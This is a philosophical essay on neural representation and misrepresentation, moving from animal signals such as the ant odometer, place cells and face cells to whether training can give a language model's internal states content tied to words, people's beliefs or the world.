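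A better reply is to find signals that do something no relay could. In *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, Miłkowski (2015) requires a representational mechanism to pick out a target, specify some of its characteristics and evaluate that information. A mousetrap doesn't qualify, because when it closes on a finger, nothing in it registers that the finger isn't a mouse. A rat planning a route seems to qualify. When a rat stops at a difficult place in a maze, place cells that normally fire up to about a metre further along the path start firing. Researchers think that another brain area, the ventral striatum, then evaluates the path by its likely reward. The cells can't just be relaying the rat's location, since the rat isn't there yet. If it takes the path and finds no food, the difference between the expected and actual reward can change what it does next time. Parts of this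 account are still hypothetical. In particular, researchers know little about how the expectations become linked to specific actions.

Ramsey's challenge therefore doesn't rule out all neural representation, and Ramsey accepts that a structure can represent if a system uses it as a map or model. There is a good case that place cells meet this condition, and perhaps the ant's odometer does too. The case is weaker for the nerve endings in the cornea. They have one main use and no known means of checking their signals, so we may learn nearly as much from "the ending misfired" as from "the ending's signal was false".

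### A gloss for the reader

Frances Egan allows that neuroscientists find it useful to talk about content, but denies that content is part of their explanations. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument. Content explains something only if it belongs to the theory itself, and for that it must meet two conditions:

(a) Scientists sort the states they study partly by content, so that a change of content would make a difference to the system.

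(b) A natural relation, and not the scientists' convenience, determines what the content is.

Egan thinks that scientists sort states by the mathematical functions they compute, not by their content. Her example is a mechanism in early vision that smooths an image and picks out places where the brightness changes sharply. It could compute the same function in surroundings where its output correlated with something other than the edges of objects. The theory also includes the steps of the computation and what the states normally correlate with. Egan thinks that this is enough to explain both success and failure without content, which she regards as a *gloss* that helps readers see why the theory matters. A researcher could describe certain cells as representing two dots above a curved line, but she describes them as representing faces because her readers care about faces.

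Heemskerk replies with a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in monkeys that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. From these they derived 25 measures of shape, such as the position of the hairline, and they used another 25 measures for appearance, such as the texture of the skin. A face then becomes a list of 50 numbers, **x**, and each cell has its own list of 50 weights, **a**. The cell's response depends on the *dot product* of the two lists:

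**a** · **x** = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Suppose there were only one measure of shape and one of appearance, and a face scored 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with weights (2, 0) would give 2 · 3 + 0 · 1 = 6, and a cell with weights (0, 2) would give 0 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 2. Both cells do the same kind of calculation, but one responds to shape and the other to appearance. Chang and Tsao sort cells by this difference rather than by location, since each brain area they studied contained some cells of both kinds.

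Egan could answer that (2, 0) and (0, 2) define two different functions, so the mathematics does distinguish the cells. Heemskerk points out that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has its weights, and that we understand what the cell contributes to recognising faces only when we know that the first number measures shape. That seems right, but Egan already allows explanations to use facts about what a cell's activity correlates with. Heemskerk also imagines that the cells came to carry information about sounds instead of shapes. Either the monkey could no longer recognise faces, or its brain would need a new way of doing so. Heemskerk accepts that the mathematical function would also change in the second case, so Egan could attribute the difference to the mathematics.

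Heemskerk has a stronger answer to condition (b). A cell's activity correlates with many things, but the rest of the brain can use only some of these correlations. Suppose that a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, and that the cells it connects to respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter with an electrode could distinguish the two colours from this neuron's firing, but the animal's brain couldn't. What the system can detect and decode therefore limits the content, regardless of what interests an outside observer. In Chang and Tsao's case, what the brain can decode is still partly a hypothesis. They showed that they themselves could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, and they think it likely that the monkey's brain uses a similar method.

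Decoding doesn't supply a standard of correctness. A decoder can recover the fuel level from a gauge with swapped wires as easily as from one wired correctly. To say that a face cell responded wrongly, we need to know what its response is for, and Egan doesn't list that as part of the theory. But she does list what the states correlate with in *normal* conditions, and she says that the theory explains *success*. If we need facts about function to understand "normal" and "success", her theory already contains much of what a teleosemanticist means by content.

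### Two contents in one state

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that content depends on researchers because neuroscientists often assign several contents to a single neural state. Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched dots that moved mostly left or right and were mostly red or green. On each trial a cue signalled whether the monkey should report the movement or the colour. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to a mixture of things, including movement, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Yet the researchers could use the activity of the whole population to read movement and colour separately.

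Hacohen and Vishne explain how this is possible with two neurons. Let X be the strength of movement to the right and Y the amount of red, and suppose the neurons' firing rates are

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Neither rate alone determines X or Y, but the two together determine both:

X = n₁ + n₂ and Y = n₁ − n₂

If X is 6 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at rates of 4 and 2. The sum of the rates, 6, gives the movement, and the difference, 2, gives the colour.

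Hacohen and Vishne start from the idea that representation is *exclusive*, meaning that to represent X is to represent only X. If a state means "red", it is false of a green dot moving left, but if it means "red or moving left", it is true of that dot. They compare this with legal marriage. Where the law allows only one spouse, someone can have two only by being married to each under a different country's laws. Likewise, a state can have two contents only if it has each relative to something different.

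Hacohen and Vishne deny that two biological functions can play the same role as the two countries. If a state has both functions, both exist in nature, and nothing in nature isolates one from the other. Researchers isolate them by focusing on movement in one analysis and colour in the next. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the contents depend partly on the researchers and so aren't original.

This last step is doubtful. Your tongue helps you both taste food and swallow it. If an infection stops you tasting but you can still swallow, your tongue is failing at one function and performing the other. This is true even when we take both functions into account. A neural state could likewise be wrong relative to one function and right relative to another.

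Suppose an experimenter raises the rates of both neurons by 1, to 5 and 3. The sum is now 8 and the difference is still 2, so the state is wrong about the movement and right about the colour. We could say that the sum and the difference are separate vehicles, or that the whole state has a content with two parts, like a map that shows both roads and hills. Either way, the contents have separate correctness conditions. Hacohen and Vishne themselves note that a population can misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly.

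Their argument does show that calling such a state "false" is incomplete unless we say what it is false about. We also need evidence that both contents have functions. There is some in this case, since the monkeys learned to use both features, and the one they were supposed to ignore still slightly affected their choices. Hacohen and Vishne's conclusion covers only the representations that neuroscientists talk about, and they don't claim that human thoughts lack original content.

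### From tracking to truth

Like teleosemanticists, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that features of the world reliably cause certain states in animals, that these states affect what the animals do, and that selection has favoured them for both reasons. But they deny that this gives the states truth conditions. On their view, a state can have the function of guiding an animal's responses to something without having the function of representing how things are. They call the task of explaining the second kind of function in terms of the first the *Hard Problem of Content*. They think that truth and falsehood arise only with social practices such as making claims.

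In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply that Hutto and Myin combine the demand that a state can be true or false with the demand that it represents its object in a particular way. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Mann and Pain think teleosemantics meets the first demand and needn't meet the second.

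On the first demand, they accept that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce truth, but they argue that Millikan's theory doesn't start from correlations. A tree's rings correspond to its age because of how trees grow, whether or not anyone uses them. A bee's dance is *supposed* to correspond to the position of food, because dancing and following dances evolved together. The rule that evolved with these behaviors gives the dance its truth condition, even if the correlation fails on this occasion. A dance can also be true by luck. If a bee mistakenly dances in the wrong direction and there happens to be food there, the dance is true, and the bees that follow it will be fed.

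Mann and Pain also discuss John Haugeland's argument that a whole species can't be wrong. In his example, birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same response, although most striped butterflies are edible. Haugeland says that the birds aren't mistaking stripes for yellow, because this is how normal birds of the species respond. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland requires certain commitments for objective error but hasn't shown that these can't come from functions. Millikan's theory suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding butterflies helped earlier birds when the butterflies were poisonous, so the signal's content is "poisonous". The signal is therefore false of an edible striped butterfly, even if every bird in the species responds the same way.

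It is less clear that teleosemantics can set the second demand aside. Hutto and Myin think that a state has definite content only if it presents its object in a particular way, and the dispute about the frog suggests that selection often doesn't settle which way that is. But a signal can be false without having fully definite content, as when a damaged frog snaps at a hand. Hutto and Myin agree that animals' states are directed at things and can fail to fit them, so Mann and Pain suspect that the two sides would disagree only about words if the second demand were dropped.

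### Codes that depend on the experiment

Researchers say that a neuron's firing *encodes* a feature of a stimulus even more often than they say it *represents* one. In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to this talk of encoding. He points out that the relation between the firing and the feature usually depends on details of the experiment that the firing carries no information about.

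Suppose a neuron in the visual system fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar and 20 times for a slanted one, and that halving the bar's contrast halves both rates. An experimenter who always uses full contrast can infer from a rate of 20 that the bar is slanted. But a vertical bar at half contrast also produces a rate of 20, so the rest of the brain, which lacks the experimenter's information about contrast, can't determine the bar's orientation from that rate alone.

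One reply is that the brain has more than one neuron to go on. Suppose a second neuron has the opposite preference, firing 20 times for the vertical bar and 40 times for the slanted one. Then the rates are:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, full contrast | 40 | 20 | 2 : 1 |
| Vertical, half contrast | 20 | 10 | 2 : 1 |
| Slanted, full contrast | 20 | 40 | 1 : 2 |
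| Slanted, half contrast | 10 | 20 | 1 : 2 |

The ratio depends only on the angle, so contrast need not affect cells that respond to the ratio. This doesn't fully answer Brette, because other details, such as the width of the bar, might also affect the ratio. But a signal doesn't have to carry information about everything its usefulness depends on. A beaver's splash, for example, is useful only where the water is deep enough to dive into, but it carries no information about depth. Brette's point therefore counts more against reading a neuron's content from a curve plotted in one set of experimental conditions than against a theory that looks to the conditions in which the signal performed its function.

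Other neuroscientists share part of his complaint. Lee de-Wit and colleagues, whom Heemskerk discusses, argue that researchers usually ask what they themselves can learn from brain activity instead of what information the rest of the brain can use. Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information they could decode from the brain was statistically related to behaviour.

Brette adds that a code informs only someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. A consumer in Millikan's sense doesn't need to know this, because it only has to respond in a way that suits the condition. Brette's last objection is harder to answer. Neurons affect each other in loops, and what an animal senses depends on how it has just moved, so a chain from stimulus to code to response may be a poor description of the brain. If so, there may be no clear line between the cells that produce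 a signal and those that use it. The brain could still represent things, though, and Brette himself thinks that perception requires an internal model of how sensations and actions are related.

### One mistake in three bodies

The case for content is strongest where different physical mechanisms go wrong in the same way. An ant measures how far it has walked by its strides. A honeybee judges how far it has flown largely by how much of the scene has moved past its eyes. Sailors once measured distance by timing how fast a knotted rope ran out behind the ship. Suppose each of them registers only a fraction k of the distance it covers, and stops when it has registered the distance D. Then the distance it actually covers is

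D / k

If an animal has to travel 10 metres but registers only two-thirds of the distance it covers, it will go 15 metres, which is close to what the ants on stilts did. A bee flying unusually high would overshoot because the ground seems to pass more slowly. A ship whose log line had its knots too far apart would overshoot in the same proportion. We could explain each case separately in terms of legs, eyes or rope, but we would miss that in all of them the quantity used to measure distance was too low.

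We can also keep the body the same and change the world. If its nest had been 15.3 metres along the channel, a typical ant on stilts would have got home with the same strides and the same firing in its brain. So the firing alone can't explain why the ant failed to get home. The failure depended on the relation between the firing and the nest's position, and calling the signal false describes that relation.

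A sceptic can explain why the ant missed its nest without mentioning content, by saying that it walked 15.3 metres when the nest should have been 10 metres away. That explanation is complete for a single walk, but it doesn't explain why ants usually find their nests, or why an ant that wears stilts in both directions does too. To explain those successes, we have to mention that the ant relies on a measure of distance, and that the same error on the way out and the way back cancels. Egan could accept all this as part of her theory about computations and correlations. A realist adds that the measure exists because matching the distance got earlier ants home.

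This also suggests an answer to the soprano example. The meaning of her word doesn't help to break the glass. But suppose a stagehand lowers the curtain whenever she sings "farewell", because he learned in rehearsals that the word comes at the end of the act. The sound triggers his movement, and its connection with the end of the act explains why it does. Dretske thought that content explains behaviour in this way, by explaining why a state came to control a movement. When Swampman first appears, nothing of this kind explains why his states control his movements, and their effects on his muscles would be a coincidence.

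### A controller that checks its gauges

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that we need content to explain how a sensible agent can do something that has no chance of working. Alice wants to get to her university, so she waits at a bus stop. The stop has no timetable, and she doesn't know that the bus company cancelled the service yesterday. Their argument runs as follows:

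1. Alice chooses sensible means to her goals.
2. If she does, and if she represents her situation accurately enough, she will choose means that are likely to work.
3. Waiting for this bus isn't likely to work.
4. So she doesn't represent her situation accurately enough.

If we denied that Alice misrepresents the situation, we would have to say that she is being irrational. The argument also applies to animals without language, such as a dog that digs for a bone its owner has removed. But it supports attributing content only to whole agents, so someone could accept it and still deny that any signal in Alice's brain is false.

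Bielecka and Miłkowski move from agents to signals by appealing to learning from mistakes. People can learn to hold back a movement in response to a signal that flashes too briefly to notice. If they get better at this without knowing why, some mechanism in their brains must be correcting their mistakes. Bielecka and Miłkowski claim that such a mechanism treats its own states as capable of error, and they explain this by comparing two ways of controlling a steam engine.

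James Watt's governor has two heavy balls that the engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the steam valve. Suppose the governor should keep the engine at 100 turns a minute, but its belt slips, so that the balls turn at only 80 per cent of the right speed. The engine will then settle at 125 turns a minute, because at that speed the slipping belt spins the balls as fast as they should spin at 100. An engineer can see the mistake, but nothing in the governor responds to it.

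A controller could have three separate speed indicators. Suppose the first has the slipping belt and reads 100, while the other two read 125. The controller compares them, multiplies the first indicator's readings by 1.25 from then on, and lets in less steam. A reading of 100 from the first indicator used to make the controller leave the valve alone, but now makes it close the valve. The response changed because the reading was too low. So the accuracy of the reading affects what the controller does, contrary to the sceptic's claim that truth and falsity never make such a difference.

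A sceptic can answer that the controller only compares one voltage with another. Miłkowski accepts that such checks operate on physical vehicles, and adds that a check isn't enough. A robot may scan its stored data for accidental changes without the data being about anything. Comparing the indicators also only applies a standard that is already in place, as with the angle-of-attack sensors. The ability to detect errors is therefore good evidence that a system uses its states as representations, but it doesn't set the standard by which those states are correct or incorrect.

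Requiring a system to be able to detect its own errors also seems too strict. Mark Bickhard holds that only systems with this ability have representations. Bielecka and Marcinów (2017), in *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology*, accept this but notice a problem. An animal with a delusion couldn't detect its error, so on Bickhard's theory it wouldn't be misrepresenting anything. They solve the problem by adding Millikan's historical functions to the theory. If history can make an undetected delusion false, it is hard to see why it couldn't do the same for a simple signal that nothing checks.

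### How researchers use the word

Favela and Machery gave survey participants short scenarios about how a brain responds to a stimulus. They asked how well "representation" and five other descriptions applied to the response, including that it was about the stimulus or carried information about it. Answers differed little between disciplines. On the whole, participants weren't sure whether the brain activity was a representation, and they preferred descriptions that mentioned only causes. Favela and Machery suggested that scientists should reform the concept of representation or stop using it.

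In a commentary on Favela and Machery, Andrew Richmond objects that this assumes too much about what scientific concepts are for. A concept can be useful in research without sorting all brain activity into representations and non-representations. Heemskerk recommends looking at studies that define their contents technically and propose how the brain decodes them. The scenarios also gave only a few sentences about a brain area, which leaves little room for either. A careful scientist who doesn't know what the rest of the brain does with a signal should be unsure whether it represents anything.

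Other evidence suggests that the word "representation" has several meanings. *What are we talking about?*, an essay by researchers who disagree about how to define it, reports uses that range from a simple correlation to a model of the world that works offline. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, had already surveyed authors in two research areas to look for criteria in their use of the term, and noted that the lack of an agreed definition hadn't held up their work. According to The Transmitter (2025), Favela and Machery have since argued that using the word in slightly different ways may be fine, because it may help disciplines communicate.

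Surveys like these can show whether scientists share a clear test for representation, and it seems they don't. That is a problem for philosophers who hope to find a ready-made theory of content in neuroscience. But surveys can't show that neural signals have no content, just as doctors' disagreements about how to define "disease" don't show that nobody is ill. Whether the ant's signal is false depends on ants and their ancestors, not on how many neuroscientists would call it a representation.

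### Where the sides still differ

Realists, deflationists and eliminativists can agree on everything the ant experiment measured, including how long the strides were and where the ants searched, and that the odometer normally keeps track of distance. A realist such as Miłkowski or Heemskerk holds that there is a further fact about what such a signal represents, and that this fact helps explain what the animal does. A deflationist such as Egan accepts the computation and the correlation but thinks "the nest is 3.4 metres ahead" is our way of making them easy to understand.

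Eliminativists think there are no such contents. Downey combines this with *fictionalism*, the view that we may need to talk as if something existed even though it doesn't. Scientists might be unable to work out how the brain operates without talking about representations, much as engineers treat a steel beam as a continuous solid although it consists of separate atoms. *Representation crisis* (2024), a commentary on the survey, accepts mental representations but attributes them to the whole person, who develops them within a culture. Hutto and Myin hold a similar view. They deny that simple minds have content but accept that the states of such minds have functions and can fail to fit the world.

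The disagreement with Egan is about whether anything except our interests determines which condition a signal should match. That question is easier to answer for the ant's odometer, which got ants home long before anyone studied them, than for the dopamine signal. A neuroscientist who calls the dopamine signal a report of "better than expected" may be choosing the description that suits the experiment. The disagreement with Hutto and Myin would remain even if we knew every function in the brain, because they could accept that the ant's signal failed to match the distance it was supposed to match and still deny that it was false.

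## What could fix the content of a machine's internal states

Language models are a harder case than the ant's odometer. People built them, as they built the fuel gauge, but training produced the numbers inside them, and nobody decided what those numbers should stand for. Whether the numbers have content of their own therefore depends largely on whether training can fix content in machines as natural selection does in animals.

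### How engineers train a network

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with an adjustable number, or *weight*, on each connection. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to transform these lists, and the values that a particular text produces along the way are the network's *activations*. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. In *pretraining*, engineers run the network on an enormous collection of text and measure how badly it predicts each token. The measure, called the *loss*, is typically

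L = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The loss is 2 if p was ¼, and 1 if p was ½. An algorithm works out how a small change in each weight w would affect the loss, and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After very many steps, the network continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so engineers *fine-tune* it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict which they prefer. Its scores then guide further changes to the first network's weights.

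Activations are a network's closest counterpart to the signals in a nervous system, because one layer produces them and later layers respond to them. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes their contents from any content stored in the weights. The weights stay the same between conversations, while the activations relate to Paris only when the network is processing a text about Paris.

### Whether training is selection

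Training, evolution and learning all keep some things and discard others, but they do it in different ways.

| | Evolution | Trial-and-error learning | Pretraining | Fine-tuning with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | One animal | One network | One network |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation | Varied behaviour | A calculated change in the weights | Varied responses from the network |
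| What determines which ones last | Survival and reproduction | Reward | Probability given to the actual next token | A score based on people's preferences |

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to evolution to satisfy teleosemantics. They think the crucial difference is that mutations are random, while a training algorithm moves the weights towards lower loss, but that this doesn't matter. That seems right, because Neander defines a proper function by why selection favoured a trait, not by where the trait came from. For example, hearts would still be for pumping even if mutations had tended to improve them.

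Nor does it matter that a network has no offspring, since learning changes a single individual and can still create functions.

A more serious difference is that the algorithm changes a weight because the change *would* lower the loss, before the new value has done anything, whereas a function is supposed to depend on what something has already done. But pretraining is long, and if the new value makes predictions worse on later text, later steps will change it again. A pattern of weights that lasts through most of training has therefore usually lasted because it helped. Fine-tuning with RLHF is closer to ordinary trial and error, since the network produces whole responses and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

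Training also leaves by-products, just as the heart makes a thumping sound when it pumps blood. Some weights hardly affect the loss and stay near their random starting values. So training doesn't give every pattern in a network a function, and researchers have to find out which patterns helped reduce the loss.

The content of a network's internal states need not be derived from engineers' intentions just because engineers chose the loss. A farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs has chosen the goal, but may never have thought about the nerve cells that make a hen sit still on her nest. If those cells spread because they helped hens lay, their function doesn't depend on how the farmer interprets them. Similarly, engineers' intentions explain why there was selection for good predictions, but not why one pattern of activations survived and another disappeared.

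Engineers usually freeze a model's weights after training. This is a problem for Buckner's theory, which holds that content depends on future corrections, because the only corrections left are those within a conversation. A theory based on history doesn't have this problem. It has to identify what training selected *for*.

### Four standards for one state

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations, P, that occurs when a text is about Paris. P may refer to Paris, as the word "Paris" does, but a name on its own isn't true or false. P does more than name the city when a prompt ends with "The capital of France is" and P makes "Paris" the most probable next word.

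Two unusual situations in which P occurs help to separate the standards that might apply to it. In the first, the French government moved the capital to Lyon last night, and hardly anyone has heard. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses a similar example, in which Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków. In the second, the prompt comes from a joke quiz in which every answer is wrong.

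| Standard | Content of P | Secret move | Joke quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word statistics | "The next word is likely to be 'Paris'" | True | False |
| What people write or believe | "People think the capital of France is Paris" | True | True |
| The city itself | "The capital of France is Paris" | False | True |
| The designers' intentions | "The designers want the answer 'Paris'" | False | False |

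The last row assumes that the designers want true answers to sincere questions and want the model to play along with jokes. Any two of the standards give different verdicts on at least one of the situations. If P's function is to match word statistics, a falsehood that everybody repeats isn't an error. If its function is to match people's beliefs, it is wrong only when it gets those beliefs wrong. If its function is to match the facts about France, it can be wrong even when it agrees with every book ever written.

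The standards sometimes agree. Suppose P occurs while the model processes a text about Paris, Texas, and makes the model mention the Seine. The Seine is unlikely to come up next in such a text. The text isn't about the French capital, and no reader would think it was. The designers wouldn't want the Seine mentioned there. P is in error by all four standards, so we can call it false without settling its content, as we can with the signal that makes a damaged frog snap at a hand.

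The designers' intentions are the hardest standard to apply to P, because the designers probably didn't know that P existed. Their intentions were about the model's answers, so they set a standard for P only to the extent that P affects those answers.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives the makers a different role. Ruyant treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct, rather than the world or the structure of natural language. On this view, the model mostly generates fictitious members of that class, and chatting with it means taking part in a fiction. When it outputs "Paris" after the secret move, the output is no more a false report than a line in a novel is, unless someone takes it out of the fiction and relies on it.

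Ruyant's account suits the whole model, which people build and use for their own purposes, but it less clearly settles the content of P. Nobody made up the signals in a novelist's brain, even when the sentences it produces are fiction, and some of those signals may be true or false.

### The octopus

Many philosophers would rule out the city itself as the standard, because a model trained only on text has never had any contact with Paris. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this argument in 2020. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies to one of the islanders itself. The islander may ask about coconuts and get replies that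 make sense. But the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it hasn't learned what the messages mean. They think a language model is in the same position.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the worry to an argument by Stevan Harnad. If you knew no language and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every definition would lead you only to more symbols. A neural network works with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but it seems to have the same problem.

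Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that "grounding" refers to several different relations. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory representations, for example by connecting the word "football" to stored images of people kicking a ball. But this only links one representation to another and doesn't explain how the images came to be about anything. The octopus seems to lack *referential* grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

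Coconuts indirectly affect a language model's activations, because they cause people to write about coconuts and engineers train the model on that writing. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that we are often connected to the things we talk about in much the same way. For example, we know of Julius Caesar mostly from texts. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the causal connection need not run from the object to the signal. A drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading carries information about the storm even though the storm did not cause it.

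One difficulty with this reply, according to Williams, is that people often write about coconuts when there are none around, or about coconuts that never existed, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is present. This matters less for general facts. If Lyon had been the capital of France for the past century, millions of texts would have been different, and so would the activations of a model trained on them. The texts carry plenty of information about which city is the capital, even though most of the people who wrote them weren't in Paris at the time.

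Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked for help building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. But good answers don't show that the octopus represents coconuts. Even if the islander never noticed the change, we could still ask whether it does. Showing that its inner states carry information about coconuts wouldn't settle the question either, just as information about fuel doesn't settle what the gauge with swapped wires represents. We need to know whether anything gave those states the job of matching facts about coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein think the story leaves this unclear, and they have no strong view about what the octopus can represent.

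### A map that the system uses

Some researchers hope to answer the octopus argument with structural correspondences, like the one between a rat's place cells and the places around it. Williams describes a study of models trained on text, in which the similarities between the activations for colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" roughly matched the similarities between the colours. The match was modest but statistically significant.

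Structural correspondences between internal states and things in the world are too common to establish content. Some pattern in a frog's brain may match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. In a text model, activations may also match the colours only because they match the statistics of words like "navy" and "turquoise", which people use in ways that reflect how the colours look.

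Williams therefore argues that a correspondence can ground content only if the system *exploits* it in a way that explains its success. This involves two conditions:

1. *Causal sensitivity.* Later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states. If the slight differences in colour between your neurons happened to match something in your surroundings, this would be irrelevant, because nothing in your brain responds to the colours of neurons.
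2. *Success relevance.* The system must do better at its task when the internal relations match the external ones more closely.

Language models seem able to meet the first condition. Mallory points out that their *attention heads* compute relations between activations, for example by taking their dot product. The distance between two activations can therefore affect what the model computes next.

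The second condition depends on the model's task, which Williams identifies from its training. In pretraining, the loss depends only on the next token, so if the most likely continuation is false, training favours the falsehood. In RLHF, people judge whether responses are helpful and honest, so training discourages some responses *because* they are false, and giving true answers becomes part of the task. On this view, a model that outputs "Paris" after the secret move has succeeded if it was only pretrained, but failed if it was fine-tuned.

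The task of the whole model doesn't determine the content of each part. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it does nothing else. Similarly, natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but the signals in their eyes aren't about descendants. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing physics could help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. In Williams's example, a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might first represent the correct capital and then replace it with a wrong one. The first state would have the job of matching the real capital, even though the model's task was to produce the wrong one.

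The model might also succeed by using word statistics directly. To test this, Williams proposes changing the internal states so that they match either the facts or the text more closely. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Researchers could bring the states for countries and cities closer to the real pairs in one test and closer to the common pairs in another. If matching the real pairs improves performance more, the model relies on the match with the facts. Better performance means more accurate text predictions for a pretrained model and more true answers for one fine-tuned with RLHF.

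This would be a good test of what helps a finished model, but function depends on what helped in the past. Engineers often save copies of a network during training, so researchers could repeat the test on earlier copies, which they can't do with a frog's ancestors. If a match with the real pairs improved predictions while the state was forming, that would be evidence that training preserved the state for that reason.

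### The facts or the raters' beliefs

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some fine-tuned models represent the world. On their account, a state must stand in the right causal and historical relations to what it represents. Training text provides a causal link, and RLHF provides a history of selection for accurate answers. They add that this doesn't mean the models understand language or have any idea of truth.

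*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that selection history matters but draws a different conclusion. It argues that the activations of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what *people believe*, as expressed in text and in raters' judgements. On this view, P would move from the first row of the table to the second but not reach the third.

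Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that teleosemantics draws its credibility from the case of animals, which had to feed and flee, and that language models get their connection to the world only second-hand, from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also describes the models as having access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort those truths.

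Relying on others can't be the whole problem, because bees do it too. A bee that follows a dance learns where the flowers are from another bee, but it gets fed only if the flowers are there. If every bee in the hive were wrong, they would all go hungry. A model, however, gets its reward when the rater *thinks* the answer is true, so if the raters are all wrong, the false answer gets the reward.

How much this matters depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the raters reward every answer they believe.

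- *Shared mistakes.* All the raters are wrong about the same 10 questions. A model that matches their beliefs gets a reward every time, while a model that matches the facts gets only 90 per cent of the rewards. Training favours matching beliefs, provided that the model can pick up where the raters go wrong.
- *Separate mistakes.* There are ten raters, and each is wrong about a different 10 questions. On every question, nine raters believe the true answer and one doesn't. The true answer now gets the most reward on all 100 questions, even though every rater is often wrong.

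When raters make their mistakes independently, the best explanation of why they mostly agree is that the same facts influenced each of them. A defender of world-directed content can use this to argue that the model's internal states are about those facts. But a critic can reply that the model is matching the majority's beliefs, which also happen to be right on all 100 questions. The same problem arises in Fodor's pond, where all the flies, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving.

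Neander's rule for vision, on which the eye responds to light as a means of responding to a chair, might settle whether a machine's internal state represents the facts or people's beliefs about them. Perhaps training rewards a match with people's beliefs as a means of rewarding a match with the facts. Companies surely pay raters for that reason, but if we need the companies' purposes to settle the content, then the content is at least partly derived.

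The challenge is therefore strongest where people share a mistake and training has taught the model to repeat it. It is weaker where raters check answers against reliable sources, because the facts then have more influence on the reward. For P, the history may not settle the matter, so there may be no verdict after the secret move. When people wrote most of the training text, Paris was the capital of France and nearly everyone who wrote about it knew this, so training can't have favoured matching the fact over matching the belief.

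*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have some abilities that concern the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. Having such states may make little practical difference. For example, someone who knew exactly what the best doctors believed could treat patients as well as those doctors, and would make the same mistakes.

### Pictures, tools and tests

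Many systems now process both pictures and text, and an image of a cat and the word "cat" can produce similar activations in them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the octopus argument fragile, because the argument doesn't apply to models with cameras. A camera does give a model a more direct causal link to cats than text does. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and the way these systems are trained helps explain why.

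Engineers can train a model to predict whether a picture and a caption appear together in the data. If many people have posted pictures of small foxes with the caption "cat", the model does best by matching those pictures with "cat". Although the pictures record light from real foxes, the standard for a correct match still comes from what people wrote.

On a historical theory, giving a model a body doesn't by itself give its internal states a new function. The results of its actions also have to affect its training. Google's PaLM-E, for example, connects a language model to a robot arm that can pick out a bag of crisps from other objects. If engineers had frozen the weights before attaching the arm, a failed grasp would be a failure for whoever wanted the crisps, but it would play no part in why the model's internal states exist.

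Feedback from the world can fix the content of a model's internal states. Imagine a model that plans train journeys and is rewarded in training only when the traveller arrives. If it sends a traveller to a Paris station that everyone believes is open but that has closed, the traveller doesn't arrive and the model gets no reward. When people's beliefs and the facts differ, then, training rewards only matching the facts. After enough such training, a state that selects the station would have the job of matching the real station, for much the same reason that the ant's odometer has the job of matching the distance to the nest.

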